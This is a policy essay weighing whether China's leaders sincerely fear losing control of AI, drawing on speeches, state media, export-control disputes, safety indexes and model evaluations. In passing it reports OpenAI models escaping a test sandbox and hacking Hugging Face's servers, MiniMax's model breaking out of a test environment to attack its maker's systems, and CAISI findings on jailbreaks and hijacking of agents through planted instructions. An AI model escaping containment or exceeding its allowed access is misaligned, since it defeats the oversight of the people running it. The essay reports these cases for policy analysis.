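People who see China as a potential partner quote Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 more than any other text. In the official translation, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked for laws and warning systems to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end he said that governments must make oversight "precise and effective, and constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI introduces its quotation from this passage as a warning that AI could escape human control, but leaves out the words about oversight. Those words make the sentence less clear, because "loss of control" could also mean a government losing control of an industry. The Chinese term does not settle the meaning either. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established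 definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. The glossary distinguishes between a machine that stops working as people intend and people who can no longer manage the machine.

Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, saw another possible clue in Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks". She thought "inherent" might refer to flaws in the design of models, which would bring Xi closer to Western worries about alignment. A later official explanation of Xi's remarks, published in *People's Daily* on 1 December by Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, counts against this. Zhang gives hallucinations, misuse of data and deepfakes as examples of inherent and application risks, and lists systems going out of control as a cause of secondary risks. He is one provincial official, and his reading may not be Xi's. But his article suggests that since the speech, officials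 far from Beijing have treated loss of control as one of the usual dangers.

Xi has used much the same language with colleagues, with developing countries and with his main rival. Arcesati reports that he warned a Politburo study session in January 2026 about losing control of future technologies in general. In September he told President Trump in Washington that the development of AI must be "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). This consistency makes it less likely that he devised the message for one audience, though leaders everywhere repeat phrases that commit them to nothing.

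Officials have made the phrase more specific in technical documents. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025, lists specific hazards, including loss of control, while Xi's formula names none. The committee released version 3.0 a year later, shortly before Xi went to Washington, and China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks that same month. This sequence considerably strengthens the case for the partner view, because engineers and regulators who write down hazards in detail and update the list each year have presumably been told that the subject matters. However, Framework 2.0 is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

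### The *Qiushi* article

The November article in *Qiushi* contains the most alarming language of all, referring to an "intelligence explosion" and warning about human survival. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. The article concludes that no country can handle such dangers alone, which is almost exactly the argument for treating China as a partner.

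An event in July may explain why this appeared in 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models when they escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. A week after Xi's speech, Zhong Yan retold the story on *Qiushi*'s website and asked in the headline who should take the blame for AI that may go out of control. Zhong explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the earth into paperclips, cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of complete loss of control, and wrote that more and more people see the risk as real rather than as science fiction. Zhong then blamed the incident on America's lack of attention to safety, but could have been frightened by it as well.

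Other articles from the same publishing house are much calmer. In June, Yang Jianlei wrote in *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a sister journal, that AI is a tool of production with no consciousness, and that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. Two days after the Shanghai speech, *Qiushi*'s website commentator listed the risks of AI as biased algorithms, filter bubbles and abuse of data, and did not mention loss of control. The articles become steadily more worried from June to November. This could reflect a change in thinking, but it could equally reflect differences of opinion between authors, in which case the November article is one of several opinions the Party permits.

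One reaction that jacquesthibs collected was that the article never asks anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan makes the more modest proposal that the great powers, because they distrust each other, begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. None of these would make a powerful AI system easier to control. Defenders of the partner view can reply that Qing Yuan offers them as a way to build trust, and that the article lists joint risk assessment among the kinds of cooperation that rivalry has blocked. On that reading, Qing Yuan also wants the harder cooperation but does not expect it soon.

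### A shared interest and a shared belief

Much of the argument's appeal comes from its first step, that an escaped superintelligence would harm China whether or not anyone in Beijing had considered the possibility. This is true, but it does little to show that China would be a willing partner, because governments act on the dangers they believe in and weigh them against other aims. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that both also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it very hard for them to act together.

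Dong (2025), writing from Tsinghua, makes a related complaint in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* Scientists and officials from many countries "nodded gravely" after Hinton's Shanghai speech, but Dong says their consensus is only apparent. The views of Chinese companies lend this some support. jacquesthibs has the impression that they now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, and reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". This is very close to the development that Zheng warned might escape human control, but an engineer who expects machines to match people and then stop improving has much less reason to fear it than Zheng does.

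Supporters of the partner view have two replies. One is that the specialists whom a government would send to negotiate do share the belief. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* includes an account by a participant in the unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts, which have continued through years of bad relations and have covered loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. The participant found that many experts on both sides had similar concerns. These shared concerns are useful for cooperation, but experts who have chosen to attend meetings about AI risk do not represent either country's elite.

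A better reply to the critics is that they ask more of China than of the United States. American officials also disagree about whether loss of control is a real danger, American companies also pursue self-improving systems, and President Trump has played down the need to slow development. In November, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang reported in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) that Chinese officials were pushing back against a slowdown. In the technology and policy communities they found scepticism rather than outright rejection, much like the American response. If divided opinion at home disqualified a country as a partner, neither government could negotiate with the other. The comparison does not show how much either would give up, but it lowers the standard China has to meet. Sheehan's proposals for narrow technical exchange require only that some people in each government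 think the danger is plausible and are allowed to discuss it.

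## The view that China is a rival and uses safety talk for advantage

Those who see China as a rival can accept that both countries have an interest in avoiding catastrophe. Chris McGuire led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that a terrorist who used AI to build a biological weapon could endanger both countries, and that they will have to cooperate against such risks in the long run. But writing before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he predicted that China would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He thinks China's leaders worry most about falling further behind the United States and see safety talks as a way to get the technology they need to catch up.

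This argument could hold even if Chinese officials are sincere about AI risk. McGuire put China about eight months behind and thinks its leaders expect to close the gap. An agreement that restrains Chinese developers would make that harder, while talks that bring in American chips or knowledge would help. Even leaders who feared losing control of AI might therefore bargain for advantage, so quotations from Xi Jinping do little to refute the argument.

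McGuire finds support in China's attitude to arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months after that crisis, Washington and Moscow signed their first agreements on a hotline and on nuclear tests. In 2024 China did agree with the United States that a human would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but McGuire doubts that either side would give up AI in any other military field. This history is good evidence that China would resist binding limits, but weaker evidence that it would cheat on them, because McGuire gives no examples of China keeping its arms control commitments poorly, as he says it does.

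In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on economic relations with China, told the Economic Club of New York, "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us" (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He added that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead". Their concern could still be sincere, since a country that is behind has its own reasons to ask about safety. The leader's systems are the most likely to do something dangerous that nobody has seen before.

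In June, Bessent had attributed China's interest in talks to the American lead, but by October he attributed it partly to China's alarm at its own models, which would remain even if China caught up. After talking with Vice Premier He Lifeng about uncontrolled AI agents and about cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups, Bessent told Axios that the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", and mentioned an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that he expected Beijing to agree to a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries would go on competing but had to work together to reduce risks.

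### Four motives for talking about safety

People who hold this view ascribe four aims to Beijing, and each aim predicts somewhat different behaviour.

China may want a say when governments write the rules for AI. According to Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Beijing wants to be an equal in setting standards. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, is more worried about how China would use that influence. She finds that it promotes global rules that put sovereignty and state control first and give non-governmental groups little role. This is evidence of the kind of rules China prefers, but a government truly afraid of AI would also want a say in them. The United States is trying to shape the rules too. According to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, the Trump administration and the heads of the leading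 AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards at the G7 in June. China could weaken the suspicion that it uses safety talk for advantage by accepting safety rules that others had drafted, or by doing technical work in bodies where it gets no public credit.

A second suspicion is that China wants to lead the developing world and sell it Chinese technology, and that promises of safe AI for everyone help it win allies and customers. The China Media Project writes that Beijing has launched several cooperation frameworks designed to export its AI products and its way of governing them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models in November, called the release of open-weight models a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence on China. The committee chairmen compared it to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which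 small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 congressional warning because it was cheap and it worked.

Wang adds that the models carry the Party's information controls with them. But the US standards agency NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese and relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A model meant to spread the Party's narratives abroad would probably be censored in those languages too, though one private company's model is not enough to rule out that motive. Stronger evidence against it would be China holding back its own models for safety reasons and losing influence as a result. China had new AI export controls by late October 2026, but Concordia AI did not expect them to end open-weight releases, and a government may also restrict exports to keep valuable technology at home.

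The evidence is more direct for a third aim, looser export controls. McGuire recalls that when the two governments held their first AI talks in 2024, Washington sent technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) argued that China could strengthen its case against the controls by credibly committing to reduce AI risks, because this would answer many of the reasons for them. Two years later, the Chinese participants whose views appear in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* named export controls and US blacklists of Chinese companies as their main grievance, ahead of tariffs. Several also argued that limits on chips damage safety because they leave developers with less computing power for testing.

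That argument may be true, but someone who wanted more chips would also make it. Still, a safety pledge would do little to help China get them, because McGuire's own case for the export controls rests largely on Chinese hacking, military and intelligence operations, which a pledge about runaway AI would not affect. Chinese scientists' warnings to domestic audiences do nothing to change American export policy either.

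As a partial test, McGuire suggests holding talks on safety alone, with export controls off the agenda. If China continued with such talks and got nothing on chips, seeking advantage would look like a less important motive. The talks in autumn 2026 do not quite meet that condition. Curi and Caputo report that the September meetings in New York also covered trade and rare earths, so an outsider cannot tell whether the two sides were trading concessions on one subject for concessions on another. The superintelligence dialogue planned for Shenzhen was to include sharing testing methods, which people who suspect China of seeking American know-how could also object to.

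The last and most serious suspicion is that China encourages restraint in the United States while it catches up. President Trump appears to believe that restraint would help China catch up, whoever proposes it. Lee reports that he called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. The military writings that McGuire cites give the suspicion some background, since strategists who think the Soviet Union lost by making concessions would presumably like America to make some. But when American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry pushed back and warned against "fear-mongering". If China's aim were to slow the United States down, it would have had good reason to support the call.

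Those who suspect China of using safety talk for advantage can reply that Dario Amodei had proposed a worldwide slowdown, which would have bound China too. Beijing's reaction to a purely American pause would be more informative. Chinese officials would confirm the suspicion if they praised such a pause and sped up their own work, but it would be very hard to maintain if they criticised the pause as well.

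### What Chinese developers test and publish

People who see China as a rival also point to how Chinese companies behave. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives a widely circulated count showing that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a larger count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Reuters reported in October 2026. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine had results at or before launch. That share is far lower than three in 13, partly because the two counts measure different things.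 A company that tested its best model thoroughly and then released 20 smaller versions without results would do well in the earlier count and badly in SemiAnalysis's. Without the same figures for American companies, neither count can show how far Chinese developers trail American ones. Both counts cover only published results, and SemiAnalysis noted that companies may have tested in private.

Tests by outsiders avoid this problem. The best-known figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models for the US government. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common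 jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get round a model's refusals. The American models complied with 8 per cent. Software agents running on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely to obey malicious instructions that attackers had planted to divert them from their task. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", so the government had an interest in the outcome, but a biased choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

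Newer results are more mixed. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai), with 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. According to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of the requests both times, and no public hijacking attack succeeded against it. However, it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, where the instructions did not sound malicious. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. The 94 per cent figure is therefore accurate for one model from 2025 but out of date as a description of Chinese AI in general.

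The test design also affects the comparison. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, but it tested the American models as online services, with the companies' extra filters. This is a reasonable way to measure danger, because a criminal can also download an open-weight model and even retrain it to stop refusing. It is less useful for judging how careful a Chinese company is with its own customers, because the test leaves out any filters the company adds to its own service.

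### What Chinese rules ask companies to test

Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined what Chinese developers have to test for, in response to Western researchers, including Matt Sheehan and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who thought that Chinese and Western ideas of safety were converging. These researchers had cited, among other evidence, an AI safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville compared the pledge with a standard for generative AI that China's internet regulator released a few months later. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it at least monthly and guard against 31 kinds of risk. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, are at the top of the list. Ten of the 17 companies had helped write the standard, so Colville concluded that they probably meant the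 same thing by safety when they signed the pledge.

He then tried three approved chatbots: Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1-0528. He asked them in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. A set of sample test questions for the standard lists this request as a threat to national unity. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and praised the government's cultural work, while Alibaba's named some, along with government initiatives. Asked about democratisation in Taiwan, Zhipu's model replied that no such process existed. With three chatbots and two questions, these results are only illustrative. They show that the political tests affect what foreign users see, but not whether the companies also test for catastrophic dangers.

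Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, confirm Colville's general point from a more sympathetic position. They find that Chinese regulation mainly targets harmful content and security problems, and they recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks. But the companies' pledge has changed since Colville's example. The July 2025 version, which five more companies signed, asks signatories to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields", which may refer to catastrophic misuse. Colville himself found that two scientists who helped write the standard had also co-authored a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Scott Singer, so the same people can evidently take catastrophic risk seriously and draft censorship rules when the state asks for them.

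### Chinese and Western companies compared

Poor safety practice is also common outside China. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks, grades nine companies on 37 indicators. A panel of seven experts, including Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, assessed evidence up to 3 June 2026 and gave failing grades to one company each from the United States, China and Europe.

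| Company | Based in | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | D- | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | C- | F |
| xAI | US | F | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | F |
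| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

The institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". That is a fair description of the failures, but companies with American owners took the top four places, and no Chinese company got better than a D-. The Chinese companies also did worst in the areas that matter most for catastrophic risk. They all failed on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities, while Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta and xAI on current harms. One would expect this pattern from companies that do what Chinese regulators require. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers praised China's binding rules on content labels and incident reporting, which made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some indicators.

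Concordia AI's monitoring of individual models gives less reason to divide developers by country. Its first results, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk scores. The scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax models for hacking, biological and chemical dangers rose and then fell. Grok, made by the American company xAI, had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

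### From companies back to the government

Even if every Chinese company did badly in the index, that would not show that the Chinese government was insincere. The European Union leads the world in regulating AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute, yet its top company, Mistral, came last in the index. Few people would conclude from Mistral's score that European officials are insincere about AI safety.

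Some of the missing safety work may also have been done privately. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek's unpublished tests reportedly covered self-replication and hacking ability. In July 2025, the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology examined 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated most medium risk and two high risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the academy anonymised most of its results. If the government wanted only to look responsible, it would have little use for tests whose results foreigners can't see.

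The best answer from those who see China as a rival is that Beijing has far more power over its companies than Brussels or Washington has over theirs. Asia Society reports that Chinese developers generally treat safety as complying with rules. If so, their conduct reflects what the rules demand. Regulators who can tell every developer to keep 2,000 questions about political and other content could also make them test whether their models help with biological weapons. The leadership evidently knows about such dangers, because its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. It had still not required these tests by mid-2026, which is evidence about its priorities but does not show that it is using safety language to deceive. A government that was sincerely worried but cared more about growth and political stability would have written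 much the same rules.

Company practice is also changing quickly. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the Party-run *Global Times*, Ma (2026) reports that DeepSeek published a policy for managing systemic risks around the start of December 2026, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. DeepSeek had lost marks in the index in July for having no published framework. MiniMax left some abilities out of the public version of its new model, M4, after finding that it could break out of a test environment and attack the company's own systems. It plans to offer those abilities to a limited number of approved research institutions in China. Someone who already sees China as a rival will notice that foreigners lose access while Chinese institutions keep it. But Anthropic also restricted its Mythos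 Preview model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, to partners it had selected.

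## The view that China's leaders worry about different things

Chinese regulators make companies test their models for political content, but leave most testing for catastrophic dangers to the companies' judgement. A third group of observers thinks these rules reflect the leadership's real priorities rather than any deception. In their view, Xi Jinping and his colleagues value AI chiefly as a tool for economic growth, and fear mass unemployment, unrest, misuse by criminals and foreign enemies, and falling behind the United States. The leaders may mean what they say about losing control of AI, but they rank it below all of these.

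Matt Sheehan and Kyle Chan of Brookings hold versions of this view. The evidence comes mostly from plans and rankings, where officials have to put one aim ahead of another, which they seldom do in speeches.

### Plans for adoption

The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 covers six areas, from scientific research to the work of government, but never mentions AGI. Its targets, as the Carnegie Endowment noted, include spreading AI applications across 90 per cent of large parts of the economy within five years. Lee cites an interim target for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to pass 70 per cent adoption by 2027. A government set on building AGI first would presumably have set different targets, such as for the abilities of the best Chinese model or the computing power behind it.

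The 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy to 2030, gave Beijing another chance to announce such an aim. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) pointed out that it was the first five-year plan since today's kind of AI became popular and since the American chip controls. The plan mentions general AI only in passing. That proves little by itself, because a government can run a secret programme. But the adoption targets are hard to explain as a way to hide one, since local officials across the country have to meet them.

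Some Chinese executives describe the policy in the same way. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reports that a panel that included a senior Tencent executive and the president of Moonshot AI broadly agreed that China treats AI as a way to raise productivity across the economy, not as a race to AGI. But they were speaking to an international business audience, and Moonshot's own stated goal is AGI.

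Sheehan told Thompson that AI is "far and away" the technology Chinese leaders care about most, but that Xi values it for what it can do for a huge number of other industries.

### Backwardness as a threat

People who repeat the Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" see economic and technological weakness as itself a danger to the state, on a level with invasion or unrest. The idea has a long history. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) describes how science and technology helped rescue China from foreign aggression and internal collapse. After 1978 Deng Xiaoping relied on them to drive farming, industry and defence, and over the next four decades the economy grew about a hundredfold. Because *anquan* means both safety and security, a Chinese official can weigh an AI accident against technological backwardness, which China has already suffered, as threats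 to the same thing.

In practice the saying puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a rule that slows AI, who must show that the rule prevents more harm than the delay would cause. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, applied this reasoning at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, where he rejected American calls for a slowdown. He said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Gao need not have changed his mind since he co-wrote the 2021 paper on catastrophe from AGI. He considers AGI distant, so he could still think the danger is real and terrible without wanting to slow down for it now.

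However, the saying proves less than the people who quote it suggest. An official who became convinced that an uncontrollable AI could destroy the country would conclude that reckless development was the greater threat. The saying mainly shows what Chinese officials do by default while the evidence of danger is still disputed.

### The worries that rank higher

Concern about AI replacing workers has grown faster than the leadership's other worries about AI. Sheehan finds that it has risen sharply over two years and now appears in policy documents and state media. The Party has also begun to worry about the public's anxiety, since people who expect to lose their jobs may become a political problem before AI replaces them.

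*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects similar warnings from Chinese economists. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that the gains from technical progress do not trickle down into employment. Fu adds that Xi dislikes Western-style welfare, so the government may be reluctant to build the safety net that such warnings call for.

Other people in Fu's survey worry about wasted money. Xi asked officials in July 2025 whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of China's internet regulator, said that year that large models were overhyped and still far from being proper tools of production. Someone who doubts that a model can do useful work in a factory is unlikely to worry about one escaping human control. The survey also includes Andrew Yao's warning of existential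 risk, but most of the other people in it are thinking about jobs, debt and growth. The security services have different concerns again. The minister of state security put deepfakes and influence operations first in a September 2026 essay that, as The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out, does not mention human extinction.

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank under the industry ministry, proposed ranking AI risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved. The academy gave loss of control over AGI a "medium-low priority", according to *AI Safety in China #24*. It accepted that the harm would be very severe but thought it unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium, because they are much more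 likely, though less damaging. The academy still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

The same institution focused its practical work on the risk of hacking. In its tests of Chinese coding models, people without expertise could get working attack code in about a third of attempts.

This is the most direct evidence for the view, because the academy's researchers had to compare one danger with another. But they work for a ministry responsible for industrial growth, and their ranking is not the Politburo's. Their criteria also made the result almost inevitable. If immature technology lowers a risk's priority, a danger from a machine that does not yet exist cannot rank near the top until the machine is built, however many people it might kill.

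### What the Foreign Ministry called fear-mongering

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a reporter's question about the essay and similar American appeals. Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to the English version in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, took the remark as a sign that Xi had rejected a slowdown, and others took it as Beijing's judgment on fears of AI in general.

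The Chinese wording is narrower. Guo objected to people spreading "threat narratives" (威胁叙事). In *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*, a report for state television, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe the question as being about American companies that call China's AI development a threat to the United States. Amodei had argued that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo was probably complaining about how Americans talk about China, so his answer is poor evidence that Beijing considers loss of control a fantasy.

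Sheehan and Zhuang reach the same conclusion from the timing. In June and July, Anthropic executives, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and more than a thousand employees of AI companies said that safety might require a slower pace. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but the government didn't comment. Amodei's essay, unlike the earlier statements, asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. State media and the ministry responded within days, and *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang think that when someone combines a policy proposal with an attack on the Party, the Party will always answer the attack. Other factors could also explain why the government was silent earlier in the summer. Three chief executives calling for a slowdown at once, less than two weeks before a summit,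 would be harder for any government to ignore than the earlier statements.

The reaction still fits the view that Beijing worries more about falling behind than about losing control. Chinese experts told Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate were trying to contain China. People who interpret a safety proposal first as a competitive move are likely to be thinking mainly about the competition. Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found more varied opinions. Many sceptics doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable, but some influential members of the policy community said in conversation that they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response.

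### Whether China is racing to AGI

The view that China's government is occupied with jobs and factories would be wrong if its leaders wanted AGI above all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* argued that the real race was among American companies, wrote in The Wire China with the independent researcher Kristy Loke that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national goal and might not even find it desirable. Most influential policy advisers, they wrote, thought that current methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also saw no sign of the huge investment that a Chinese Manhattan Project would need. They added that American companies used fear of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation at home.

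Chan made a related case in March 2026, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. He argued that Chinese developers were competing hard, but over efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, partly because they lacked chips and partly because Beijing's policy favored those goals. He treated Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba as exceptions, but they run two of China's most important AI developers.

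Four months later, the public learned more about Liang's plans when a transcript of a nearly four-hour meeting he held with investors in May spread across Chinese social media. DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but a Chinese newspaper said that an institution involved in the investment had verified it (EconoTimes, 2026, *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research*). Jiang (2026) had already reported in June, before the leak, that Liang repeatedly told investors he was pursuing AGI (*How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

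The transcript also included a route to AGI, which Hong Kong Economic Journal's *DeepSeek丨梁文鋒:公司長期目標是做AGI 不追求利潤最大化* summarises in three stages. First, models must learn continually from experience, as people do. They could then take over more human work, including AI research, so that AI speeds up its own development. This is recursive self-improvement, though Liang expects it to be gradual. Robots and other embodied systems would come last. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found a different view among Chinese scientists, who tend to think that human-level intelligence requires interaction with the physical world. Liang spoke often of "restraint" at the meeting, but he meant low prices and modest profits.

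Other companies talk in similar terms. jacquesthibs quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot name it as their goal, and that other laboratories discuss self-improving systems on calls with investors. He cited these statements to support his dissent from the expert consensus. Chorzempa also thinks Chinese laboratories expect to build on American solutions to the hard problems of alignment and security. That would explain how a company could pursue a dangerous technology while doing little safety research of its own. Relying on American companies is a gamble, because they may not solve those problems or may not share the answers.

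By the end of 2026, American companies were no longer the only ones racing to build AGI. The evidence about the Chinese state has changed much less. The state supports some AGI research, such as a programme under the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu, but Zhu complained in 2025 that foundational work had become marginal. Nor is DeepSeek funded and supplied like the favoured laboratory of a crash programme. Liang described computing power as its biggest constraint and hoped to buy chips at a reasonable price, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026), and the company had just raised outside money for the first time. In October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still concluded that China did "not yet" appear bent on racing to superintelligence. However, Chinese companies could build AGI even if Beijing does not seek it, and the government's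 greater interest in factory software would not reduce the danger if their systems became uncontrollable.

### Narrow agreements and a general slowdown

A government with these priorities has good reasons to cooperate on preventing AI misuse. Criminals who use AI to attack banks or power grids threaten both growth and stability, and an agreement to stop them would barely slow China's development. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Forlini that the two governments could explore principles against such attacks by non-state groups. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that the governments have reached limited agreements on specific issues before, but that verification would be difficult. Paul Triolo, who thinks Xi wants a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, told Forlini that the two sides had yet to agree on which models to test and how.

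The same priorities make a general slowdown look unattractive, because China would give up some of what it values most to prevent something its advisers think is unlikely to happen soon. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington would have to back its offer with threats. Chen believes that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and will set his own pace.

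This pessimism may overstate how much a slowdown would hurt China. If training more powerful models were limited, Chinese factories and hospitals could still adopt existing ones, which is their role under AI+. A country that is behind might even welcome a pause that binds the country ahead. DeepSeek would lose more from a pause than the provinces would, and China as a whole would lose most if the pause came with tighter chip controls, as in Amodei's version.

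Beijing could also rank the risks differently without changing its values. In November 2025, the academy gave loss of control a low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term and the technology was immature. Eight months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. Both reasons had weakened by the time *Qiushi* warned about human survival in November 2026.

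## Which Chinese actions count as costly signals

If Beijing began to give loss of control a higher priority, outsiders could hardly tell from speeches, because Xi Jinping and his diplomats already say that AI must stay under human control. Outsiders would have to look at the government's actions and ask whether a government with no fear of catastrophe would have done the same. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly to explain how a state can convince a rival that it means what it says about war.

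### Cheap talk, tied hands and sunk costs

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not it is true. It can still be useful between people who want the same outcome, such as two drivers signaling which way they will turn. It is much less useful between rivals, because a government that doesn't intend to restrain itself gains as much from sounding responsible as one that does.

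In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a leader to be more convincing. One is tying hands, or making a commitment that would be costly to break. A president who publicly promises to defend an ally loses nothing at the time, but voters may punish the president for backing down later. The other is sinking costs, or spending something up front that the leader cannot get back, such as the money needed to mobilise an army.

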